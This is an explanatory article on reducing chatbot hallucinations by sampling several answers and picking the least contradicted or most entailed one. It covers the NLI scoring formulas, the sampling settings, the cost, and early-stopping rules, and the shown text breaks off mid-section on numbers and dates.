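# Choosing the least contradicted or most entailed of several sampled answers to reduce chatbot hallucination

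## What the method does and what it rests on

A chatbot built on a large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Researchers use this variation to reduce false answers. A program draws several answers to one question, measures how far they contradict or support one another and how well each fits the question, and shows the user only the one that scores best. The method needs no retraining or outside database, but it assumes that agreement among a model's answers is a reasonable sign of truth, which holds for some kinds of error and not for others.

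### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the question and the text so far. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, write the probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *x* as the product of these steps:

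p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The software around the model then turns the probabilities into words. It can take the most probable token every time, which produces the greedy answer, the usual baseline in tests. Or it can sample, picking each token at random according to those probabilities. Two sampled answers may first differ at a single name or date. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of each answer fits the name or date already chosen.

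A setting called temperature, written T, controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides each token's raw score by T before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 they become 67% and 33%. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, which is why the greedy answer is also called the answer at temperature 0.

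How much the answers vary depends on the question as well as the temperature. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a model completing "Lionel Messi is a". If its training text mentions Messi often, the model will put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions, so repeated sampling will return different ones.

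### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its source material. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

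The definition covers both factual accuracy, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with a text that the model was given. An answer can be accurate but unfaithful. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the user's text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model correctly answers 1998. In summaries of documents, unfaithful additions are usually also inaccurate. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. These were mostly additions that the document did not support, and over 90% of those additions were false.

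The distinction also affects how researchers measure success. Many tests compare a chatbot's answer with a short reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates two marking rules. Under a faithfulness rule, an answer fails if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. Under a correctness rule, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific, checkable detail is false. If the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference is "Shakespeare", the answer "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford" fails under the faithfulness rule but passes under the correctness rule. A marker that accidentally applies the stricter rule will count true elaborations as hallucinations, so a reported hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

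*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) treats both kinds of failure as a mismatch with some reference "world", which may be a knowledge base or a source document. Choosing among sampled answers is unusual because a program that compares them only with one another uses the other answers as its reference, instead of the facts or a document.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

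The comparison often relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether a first text, the premise, entails a second text, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of 570,152 such pairs by showing people photo captions and asking for new sentences of each kind. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise:

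- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors." If the caption is true, this is true as well.
- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.
- **Neutral:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The caption leaves this open.

The standard is what an ordinary reader would judge very likely true given the premise, which is looser than proof in formal logic. Readers do not always agree. When Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs, all five labels matched for 58% of the pairs, and at least three matched for 98%.

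The judgement depends on the order of the two texts. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" entails "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one because it leaves out the year. An NLI model therefore takes an ordered pair of texts and returns a probability for each of the three labels. The probability of "entails" is the entailment score, and the probability of "contradicts" is the contradiction score. Swapping the two texts can change both scores.

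Context can change the label too. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they describe different ones. They conflict as answers to a question about one shipwreck, but an NLI model that receives them without the question lacks the information to choose between the labels. A high entailment score also doesn't measure truth, since one false sentence can entail another.

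### The assumption that knowledge repeats and invention varies

Manakul and colleagues state the testable assumption on which the method rests. If a model has knowledge of a subject, its sampled answers are likely to contain the same facts, but if it is making something up, they are likely to diverge and contradict one another.

There is good reason to expect this assumption to hold for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Leaving leap years aside, any person's birthday has 364 wrong answers. The rest of the training text does not help to work out the right date, so a model that has not learned it is unlikely to favour any one wrong date. Kalai and colleagues also explain why the model gives a date at all: most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on them learns to guess.

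The case for comparing samples is weaker when wrong answers tend to agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* distinguishes answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random seed, from answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a common misconception. In its example of the first kind, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Comparing samples can expose that sort of error, but it doesn't help against a misconception that every sample repeats, which is known as a self-consistent error.

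When choosing among sampled answers, how varied the wrong answers are matters most. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a majority vote can succeed even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if the right answers agree and the wrong ones differ. With ten samples, three identical right answers win the vote against seven different wrong ones, but they lose if four of the seven share the same mistake.

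Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, offer a measure of how often the right answer is within reach. They took factual questions that two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly, and asked them again in other wordings, with other instructions and at other sampling settings. About 62% of the errors came right under at least one of these variations. About 36% never did, and in the remaining 2% the model at some point expressed uncertainty without ever giving the right answer. (Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", the word that the semantic entropy paper uses for the changeable ones.)

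The 62% is an optimistic figure for a selector, because rewording a question can bring out answers that repeated sampling of the original wording would miss. The right answer was also usually rare where it did appear. For the median recoverable question, Gemma gave it in 17% of 30 rewordings and Llama in 13%. A rule that picks the answer with the most agreement would succeed there only if the wrong answers differed from one another. Kim and colleagues also ran seven existing methods that use uncertainty to find and repair errors. These methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 4% of the persistent ones. Both models are small, and the proportions may differ in larger ones, but the assumption clearly describes only some of the errors.

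### Four steps, and the difference between choosing and detecting

The procedure runs as follows.

1. **Draw.** The program samples *k* answers to the same question. These are the candidate answers.
2. **Score.** It compares each candidate with the other candidates, which gives response-response evidence, and often with the user's question, which gives query-response evidence.
3. **Choose.** A rule called the selector combines the scores and picks one candidate, for instance the one with the lowest average contradiction score or the highest average entailment score.
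4. **Release or withhold.** The program shows the chosen answer or, if its score is too low, withholds it or says "I don't know". Withholding is known as abstention.

The third step chooses an answer by ranking the candidates for one question, which works the same way even if all the scores are low. The fourth step detects errors, so it has to judge whether an answer is bad in absolute terms, and that requires a threshold that works across many questions.

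A program can be good at detecting hallucinations but bad at selecting the right answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered "2" or "3". The right answer is 1. A detector could have flagged the disagreement as a sign of error, but no selector could have picked the right answer, because none of the ten samples contained it.

Researchers describe this limit with an oracle, an imaginary selector that always picks a correct candidate if there is one. No real selector can beat it on the same candidates. In *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, Sato, Akama and colleagues measured the equivalent limit for chatbot replies that must not contradict the conversation. They used yes-no questions for which only one answer was consistent with the earlier conversation. When that answer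 was "no", beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations, produced at least one consistent candidate 77% of the time. Nucleus sampling, a common form of random sampling, did so 99% of the time.

### Where the method came from

Researchers first used NLI to choose among candidate replies with chatbots that contradicted themselves. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) cite a bot that said it was a lawyer and, a moment later, a doctor. Their bots each had a persona, a short list of sentences about the character the bot was to play. An NLI model compared every candidate reply with every persona sentence, and contradicting one lowered a reply's score in proportion to the NLI model's confidence.

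On test conversations about what the character owned or had, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to about 9%. The share that matched the reply a person had actually written rose from 30.2% to 37.3%. The researchers had added ten contradicting replies and ten agreeing ones to each candidate list, so the test shows that the reranking works when good alternatives are available. Because the persona was fictional, the test measures faithfulness to the persona rather than factual accuracy.

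Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, checked replies against what the bot had said earlier in the conversation instead of a fixed persona. They trained a contradiction detector on dialogues in which people had deliberately contradicted themselves, then used it to rerank candidate replies from BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot. They tested it at points where the bot had already contradicted itself, so the starting rates were high. With random sampling, human judges found contradictions in 69.7% of replies before reranking and 39.5% after it, while the detector flagged only 2.6% of the reranked replies. A program that picks answers by a score will look much better on that score than it does to people. Beam search made reranking harder because its candidates were often slight rephrasings of the same contradiction.

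Majority voting came from work on arithmetic and reasoning problems. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning 40 times for each problem and took the most common final answer. They expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on the result more often than faulty ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% with the greedy answer to 74.4% with voting. Weighting the votes by the model's own probabilities gave no improvement (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

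Counting votes works when a program can match answers exactly, as with numbers or options, but two paragraphs almost never match word for word. Wang and colleagues noted that the idea could extend to open text, given a way to tell "whether two answers agree or contradict each other", which is what an NLI model estimates. Bertsch and colleagues later showed that majority voting is a special case of an older technique, minimum Bayes risk selection, which picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to the other samples. In voting, the similarity is 1 if two final answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Replacing this exact match with an entailment score gives one form of the method for free text.

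SelfCheckGPT combined NLI with repeated sampling to detect hallucinations. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages at temperature 0, sampled 20 more versions of each at temperature 1, and measured how strongly those versions contradicted each sentence of the original. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 original sentences at least partly inaccurate. On a measure that combines how many inaccurate sentences a method catches with how often the sentences it flags are inaccurate, the NLI version scored 92.5, against 73 for random guessing. It scored 66 at identifying accurate sentences, against 27 for random guessing. These results solidly support the founding assumption, though they come from one early model writing mostly about people.

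SelfCheckGPT scores the original passage but does not replace it. Later systems score every sample in the same way and return the best one. One of these, *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025), outputs a verdict on hallucination and a recommended answer separately.

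## Drawing the candidate answers: how many, how varied, at what cost

Drawing more answers raises the ceiling that the oracle sets for any selector. Suppose that each draw is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* draws are then wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An oracle would achieve this figure, but a real selector's result also depends on how often the wrong answers agree with each other. For a question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time, the table compares the ceiling with a majority vote in two extreme cases. It assumes that right answers always match each other and that the program breaks ties at random.

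| Answers drawn | At least one is right | Vote succeeds if wrong answers all differ | Vote succeeds if wrong answers all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 36.3% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 54.4% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 86.3% | 9.9% |

If the wrong answers all match, drawing more of them makes the vote worse. The formula can also overestimate the ceiling for a model whose accuracy varies between questions. If a model always gets the same 30% of questions right and always gets the rest wrong, its average accuracy is 30%, and its ceiling stays there however many answers it draws.

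The gap between a selector's score and the best score possible from the same candidates varies widely. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that picks the candidate most similar to the rest. On a test of classifying contract clauses, an oracle choosing among eight candidates scored 69.7% and the selector scored 54.2%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the oracle scored 81.5% and the selector 80.3%. The TruthfulQA gap may be understated, because the oracle there picked the candidate whose wording best matched a reference answer, which is not always the most truthful one.

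### How many answers to draw

Published tests seem to disagree about how much the number of sampled answers matters. Urlana and colleagues ran HalluCounter with 3, 5 and 10 answers per question on 14 test sets. Its F1 score, which balances missed hallucinations against false alarms, changed by at most 0.01 on each set. These scores measure how well HalluCounter detects hallucinations, not the quality of the answer it recommends.

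Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, found small gains from doubling the samples from 5 to 10 in BSDetector, a program that gives an answer a confidence score. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). AUROC rose from 0.951 to 0.961 on GSM8K and from 0.769 to 0.802 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, but fell from 0.817 to 0.814 on TriviaQA.

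More candidates helped considerably in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The chatbots had to base their replies on a given text, and the program chose the reply with the highest total entailment score against the others. One test used FaithDial, a set of such conversations, and top-*k* sampling, which draws each token from the *k* most probable ones. A separate classifier judged 83.4% of replies faithful without ranking, 89.9% when the program chose among 5 candidates, 93.2% among 10 and 94.5% among 20. Wan and colleagues also tried ranking replies by the average log-probability that the model had given their tokens. This did better throughout but gained less from extra candidates, rising from 95.6% with 5 to 97.3% with 20.

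The results are compatible because the systems use extra samples differently. BSDetector scored the greedy answer, so more samples could only refine that one score. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 5 samples to 10 removes only about 29% of it. HalluCounter's verdict also depends on averages. On FaithDial, each new reply added both an option to show and a comparison for every existing reply. Probability ranking benefits only from the extra options, since a reply's own probability does not depend on the other replies. The FaithDial figures come from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, so they are a better guide to this pattern than to the gains a current chatbot would see.

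Detection is less accurate with very few samples. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, studied semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. With Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the simplest estimator had an AUROC of 0.670 with two samples and 0.734 with five. Five is a common compromise. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, for example, uses five answers at a temperature of 0.7, partly to limit cost.

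### Temperature, prompts and models

Ten nearly identical answers are little better than one. Raising the temperature makes them more varied, but too high a temperature makes each answer less likely to be right. Some systems avoid this problem by generating the answers they might show separately from those they use only for comparison. One method in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) checks the greedy answer against others sampled at temperature 1. Ciosek and colleagues use samples drawn at 1 to judge an answer drawn at 0.1. They did not tune either temperature because generating answers was expensive, so at least some of the usual settings are conventions rather than measured optima.

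Changing the prompt can help more than drawing extra samples. Chen and Mueller asked for a step-by-step explanation in the prompt for their comparison samples, but not in the prompt for the greedy answer they were judging. Without that request, AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.837 on GSM8K and from 0.817 to 0.792 on TriviaQA. On all four of their test sets, the altered prompt raised AUROC more than doubling the number of samples did. They attribute the gain to more varied answers. Step-by-step reasoning probably also made the comparison answers more accurate, which would help them expose a wrong greedy answer. Prompts with invented background information or assigned personas worked less well.

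For problems that a program can solve, *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) varies the solutions by having the model alternate between reasoning in words and writing a program. Sampling can stop early when the two methods give the same answer.

Meta's system draws 16 candidates by having each of four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick) answer once at each of the temperatures 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Fang and colleagues call this temperature stratification. The low temperatures should produce each model's most probable answers and the higher ones some alternatives, so that a model's four answers are less likely to share a mistake.

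Sixteen candidates are worth fewer than 16 independent ones if answers from the same model tend to go wrong together. For *K* models giving *M* answers each, Fang and colleagues estimate the effective number as

K × M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of one model's answers. With four models, four answers each and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 6.4. Drawing ever more answers from those four models could never raise it above 8, but adding a fifth model with four answers would reach 8 at once. The formula assumes that different models err independently, which is itself open to doubt.

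Stratification gives more variety than drawing every answer at a low temperature, and less variety but also less risk than drawing every answer at a high one. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the chance that at least one of four answers picks the less likely token is about 2% if all four use a temperature of 0.25, 19% with Meta's four temperatures and 44% if all four use 0.75. Fang and colleagues drew all eight answers at 0.7 in their benchmark tests, so those results do not show how much stratification contributes.

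### Counting the cost

The chatbot generates *k* candidate answers, and an NLI model compares every ordered pair, which takes k(k − 1) comparisons. Five candidates need 20 comparisons and sixteen need 240. Comparing the question with each answer adds *k* more, for totals of 25 and 256. A similarity measure that gives the same result in both directions needs half as many comparisons between answers.

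Generating the answers usually takes much more computation than comparing them. Chen and Mueller treat the NLI computation as negligible because NLI models are far smaller than chatbots. Their selection procedure still needs ten times as much language-model computation as a single answer, because the model generates comparison samples as well as candidates and then assesses each candidate. Comparisons require substantial computation when a large language model makes them or when there are many candidates, since doubling the number of candidates, *k*, roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

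*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces pairwise NLI with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The method converts each answer, together with the question, into an embedding and groups the answers by comparing these embeddings. Sixteen answers need 16 runs of the embedding model instead of 240 NLI comparisons.

### Why the user has to wait

The candidates do not depend on one another, so separate processors can generate them at the same time. Fang and colleagues point out that adding candidates need not lengthen the generation stage. It still increases the total computation, and the program has to wait for the slowest candidate, which matters when the models differ in speed. The comparisons can also run in parallel, but each can start only when both of its answers are finished.

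A selector must compare the finished candidates before choosing one, so it cannot display a reply word by word as the model writes it, as chatbots usually do. If it displayed a candidate early, it might have to withdraw it while the user was reading. If a reply takes ten seconds to generate, an ordinary chatbot shows the first words almost immediately, but a selector keeps the user waiting for at least ten seconds. The delay hardly matters in Meta's system, which drafts interpretations of regulations for legal experts to review, but users would notice it in conversation.

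### Reusing the words that answers share

Answers to one question often begin the same way. In *Decoding Memories*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of several replies that start "The capital of Brazil is". After the same opening, the model always computes the same probabilities for the next token. Their Decoding Memory Pipeline stores these probabilities and reuses them whenever a later answer begins with the same tokens. The choice of token can still be random, so reusing the probabilities saves computation without changing how the answers vary.

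The pipeline's other two shortcuts do change the sampling. The program repeats a stored token if it was the most probable one and had a probability above 80%. It also lowers the temperature for tokens that seem to add little to the question's wording. With all three techniques, Gao and colleagues skipped between 50% and 67% of the token computations and generated answers 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast, but used more memory. Average AUROC for hallucination detection fell by at most half a percentage point.

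These shortcuts are riskier for selection than for detection. If the model gives a wrong name 85% of its probability and the right name 15%, repeating the stored wrong name prevents it from drawing the right one on that path. Simple reuse provides most of the saving. With Llama 2 on TriviaQA, it skipped 56.9% of the computations by itself, compared with 66.8% for the full pipeline. It therefore looks like the safer choice for selection, though Gao and colleagues tested only detection.

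### Stopping early

A program can also save computation by drawing answers one at a time and stopping when more draws are unlikely to change the result. A widely used rule counts the most common answer and the runner-up. It starts by assuming that every value of the leader's true share of the two is equally likely, then uses the counts to calculate the probability that this share exceeds one half. With a threshold of 95%, four identical answers are enough to stop (96.9%), but three are not (93.8%). If one answer disagrees, the most common answer must appear six times (96.5%).

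This older rule starts with no information about how varied a model's answers usually are. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, estimate that variation from the model's answers to earlier questions. On CommonsenseQA, with the threshold at 99%, the older rule drew an average of 7.6 to 12.0 answers per question, depending on the model. Their rule drew 5.1 to 9.1, and accuracy differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. With the threshold at 95%, their rule stopped after a single answer for two of the three models, yet accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of the older rule.

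Both rules look for the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the right answer was the most common one for 87.6% of CommonsenseQA questions and among the top two for 93.3%. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake also satisfies either rule quickly, so early stopping draws the fewest samples for the errors the model makes most consistently.

Three other papers from 2026 look for better ways to decide which questions should get more samples. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, a small predictor uses the model's internal representation of the question to set the number of samples before sampling begins. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* draws a fixed first round and then adds samples where the votes disagree. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* trains a small controller to decide, and the controller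 also learned to draw more samples when answers varied. Sampling in rounds loses some of the speed of parallel generation because each round has to wait for the previous one.

These methods all count matching final answers. For free text, Ciosek and colleagues group answers by meaning and keep sampling until their estimate of semantic entropy is precise enough. They matched the standard method's detection performance with 59% as many samples.

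Early stopping also creates a billing problem when a company charges for each sample. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, show how a dishonest provider could charge for extra samples while appearing to follow the stopping rule. Suppose the first four answers are all A, which meets the 95% threshold. The provider secretly draws a fifth and gets B. It reports the order as A, A, A, B, A, which never meets the threshold, and can now charge for at least two more answers. Providers can overcharge most on hard questions because the answers vary more. In the paper's experiments, providers could still overcharge even under the best audit that would wrongly accuse no more than 10% of honest providers.

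## Scoring pairs of answers for contradiction and entailment

The program runs an NLI model on the candidate answers two at a time and averages the results to score each one. Published systems use different formulas for this, which give similar results when two answers clearly agree or clearly conflict, but very different results when the answers are mostly unrelated.

### From a pair of answers to a score for each candidate

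The NLI models in these systems are mostly versions of two open models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, which researchers have trained further on labelled pairs of sentences. The program joins the two answers into one input, with the premise first. The model produces a raw score for each label: z_e for entailment, z_n for neutral and z_c for contradiction. It converts these into three probabilities, E, N and C, which add up to 1. The probability of contradiction, for example, is

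C = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_n) + exp(z_c))

HalluCounter uses the simplest kind of average. For *k* answers, Urlana and colleagues calculate the entailment score of answer *i* as

Eᵢ = (sum of Eᵢⱼ over every other answer j) / (k − 1)

where Eᵢⱼ is the entailment probability for answers *i* and *j*. They average the neutral and contradiction scores in the same way, so each answer ends up with three numbers.

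Suppose a chatbot is asked three times which metal is the most abundant in the Earth's crust. Two answers say aluminium, which is right, and one says copper. If the contradiction probability is 0.02 between the two aluminium answers and 0.95 between copper and either of them, each aluminium answer averages 0.485 and the copper answer averages 0.95. If two of the three had said copper, the correct aluminium answer would have averaged 0.95.

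### What happens to "neutral"

Manakul and colleagues leave the neutral class out. SelfCheckGPT's contradiction score for a sentence and one sampled passage is

exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

which is the same as C / (E + C). The program averages this over all the samples.

BSDetector counts everything except contradiction as agreement. Chen and Mueller run the NLI model on both orders of a pair, which gives two contradiction probabilities, C and C′, and define the similarity of the two answers as

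½ × [(1 − C) + (1 − C′)]

Wan and colleagues ranked chatbot replies by an Agreement Score that counts only entailment. A candidate's score is the sum of E between it and each of the other candidates. Every candidate has the same number of comparisons, so averaging would give the same ranking.

*HALO* (Elaraby, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale from −1 for total contradiction to 1 for full agreement, with neutral at 0. Its program, HaloCheck, compares answers sentence by sentence and averages the results over all pairs to get one score for the whole set. Averaging only the pairs that include a particular answer would score that answer instead. The simplest formula with the same scale is E − C, the entailment score minus the contradiction score.

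The table applies each formula to four pairs of answers with invented probabilities, assuming that both orders of a pair give the same result. A high number means disagreement in the SelfCheckGPT column and agreement in the others.

| Pair of answers | E, N, C | SelfCheckGPT: C / (E + C) | BSDetector: 1 − C | Agreement Score: E | E − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
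| Unrelated, slightly nearer entailment | 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Unrelated, slightly nearer contradiction | 0.01, 0.95, 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Conflict | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.88 |

The NLI model assigns a 95% probability to neutral for both middle pairs, but SelfCheckGPT's formula scores one of them 0.20 and the other 0.80. The formula leaves out the neutral class, so the score depends only on the ratio between two very small probabilities, which may be little more than noise.

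BSDetector's formula has a different problem, since it scores one of the unrelated pairs at 0.99, higher than the pair that agrees. An evasive reply such as "It depends on how you measure it" contradicts almost nothing, so it would score very high. Counting only entailment prevents this, but scores irrelevant and contradictory answers almost the same. Of the four formulas, only E − C clearly separates agreement, irrelevance and conflict.

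The neutral class matters most for invented details. If one answer includes a made-up prize and the others don't mention it, they neither support nor contradict it. This lack of support lowers the answer's entailment score but doesn't affect its non-contradiction score.

NLI models also misjudge which pairs are neutral. *A Linguistic Investigation of Machine Learning based Contradiction Detection Models* (2022) gives a German example in which one customer likes a company's approach to organic oils and another praises a retailer's goodwill. The model labelled the two comments a contradiction, although they are about different things.

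*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) distinguishes neutral pairs that give a reader no strong reason to choose either entailment or contradiction from those that give strong reasons for both. Two answers that name the same author but different years could fall into the second group, and E − C might then be close to 0, as it is for two unrelated answers. According to the paper, human annotators agree least about neutral pairs in many NLI datasets.

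HalluCounter's results suggest that using contradiction alone leaves out useful information. Urlana and colleagues trained classifiers on different combinations of NLI scores, taken both between answers and between the question and each answer. On eight test sets of science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, adding entailment to contradiction raised the F1 score of one type of classifier on seven sets and left it unchanged on the eighth. On the set with human labels, F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Adding neutral scores changed F1 by at most 0.02 on any set, probably because any two of the three probabilities determine the third. A formula therefore doesn't need a separate term for neutral if it includes both entailment and contradiction.

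### Which answer comes first

Entailment depends on which answer is the premise, and this can bias the scores. Specific answers entail vaguer ones, so using each candidate as the hypothesis favours vague answers, while using it as the premise favours detailed ones. Averaging the scores from both orders reduces this bias. SelfCheckGPT always uses the sampled passage as the premise, which suits its purpose of checking whether the samples support a particular sentence.

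If one statement contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a model's verdict should not depend on their order. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested large language models on pairs of mathematical statements and found that reversing the order changed the verdict for about a tenth of the contradictory pairs. Chen and Mueller average the scores from the two orders for this reason. HaloCheck assumes that both orders give the same score, which halves the number of comparisons but does not correct any such errors.

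Some methods instead treat two answers as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) contrasts this yes-or-no test, which sorts answers into groups, with graded scores that keep degrees of agreement. The test would put the earlier sentences about Marie Curie's birth, one with the year and one without, in different groups, but averaging the graded entailment scores from both directions would rate them as partly agreeing.

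### Turning short answers into statements

Chen and Mueller warn that contradiction scores can be unreliable for single words, which are probably rare in NLI training data. "Copper" and "Aluminium" are competing answers to the question about the Earth's crust, but neither word makes a claim on its own. Combining each answer with the question gives "The most abundant metal in the crust is copper" and "The most abundant metal in the crust is aluminium", which cannot both be true.

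A fixed template or a language model can do the rewriting. A language model handles more kinds of question, but it may add a detail or correct a mistake, so that the program scores a claim the chatbot did not make. Rewriting also makes simple word matching less useful, because the two statements share seven of their nine distinct words even though the original answers have none in common.

BSDetector keeps the short answers and adds a term for exact matches. Its combined similarity is

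0.8 × s + 0.2 × r

where *s* is the NLI similarity, and *r* is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. If the NLI model wrongly gave "Copper" and "Aluminium" a similarity of 0.95, the combined score would be 0.76. Two answers of "Copper" with the same NLI similarity would score 0.96.

The extra term helps only when matching answers use the same words. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same thing in the context of one question but score zero on word overlap.

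### Splitting long answers into sentences or facts

A single comparison of two long answers gives one set of probabilities for what may be dozens of claims. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of an answer against the complete samples, then averages the sentence scores. HaloCheck splits both answers into sentences and compares those of one answer with those of the other.

A sentence can still contain both a true claim and a false one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Generations via Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement*, therefore have a language model list the separate facts in each answer. For each fact, the model then takes another answer as true and decides whether the fact is true, false or inconclusive. The fact's endorsement score is

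(number of other answers for which the verdict is "true") / (N − 1)

where *N* is the number of answers. "False" and "inconclusive" both count as zero, so this method, like the Agreement Score, does not distinguish missing support from conflict. A candidate's score is the average over its facts.

The instructions require each fact to be a self-contained sentence. Otherwise, splitting an answer could leave "He won it again in 1972" without showing who won what. In the 2022 study of contradiction detection, incomplete sentences often led the model to report contradictions that were not there.

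Checking facts individually takes many more comparisons than checking complete answers. When Wang, Song and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B for short biographies, it produced about 17 facts per answer. Checking every fact in ten such answers against the other nine answers takes about 1,500 comparisons, whereas comparing each pair of complete answers in both orders takes 90.

Comparing a fact with only the three most similarly worded facts from the other answer shortens each check. In a test of choosing among ten biographies, it also slightly raised the share of correct facts in the chosen biography, from 58.2% to 59.6% with Llama 2 7B and from 66.5% to 67.7% with the 70B version. Most of a long answer is irrelevant to any one fact, and leaving it out seems to do no harm to the choice.

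Averaging over facts can hide a serious error. If one of 17 facts goes from full endorsement to none, the candidate's average falls by only 0.06. When every claim must be right, a program could use the lowest fact score instead.

### Long texts, numbers and dates

Urlana and colleagues noticed that their NLI model often gave high entailment and contradiction scores to long answers and to pairs unlike those in its training data. They list the high entailment scores for long texts among HalluCounter's limitations. If candidates differ in length, choosing the answer with the highest entailment score could favour long answers just because they are long.

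Scoring is difficult partly because NLI training data looks so different from chatbot answers. In the dataset Bowman and colleagues built from photo captions, people wrote each hypothesis to have a particular relationship to its premise. *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?* (2023) points out that pairs of machine-written sentences have no such planned relationship, but argues that NLI labels can still be useful for them.

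Training data can also teach a model misleading shortcuts. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) notes that hypotheses with extra details are often neutral, so a model may learn to label any new information as neutral. In one example, the premise is that a man wearing only red pants does a trick on a ladder, and the hypothesis is that he is wearing a black shirt. The word "only" makes this a contradiction, but the model predicted neutral.

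Elaraby and colleagues give three examples of how NLI scores handle numbers and dates, using basketball questions and five sampled answers to each:

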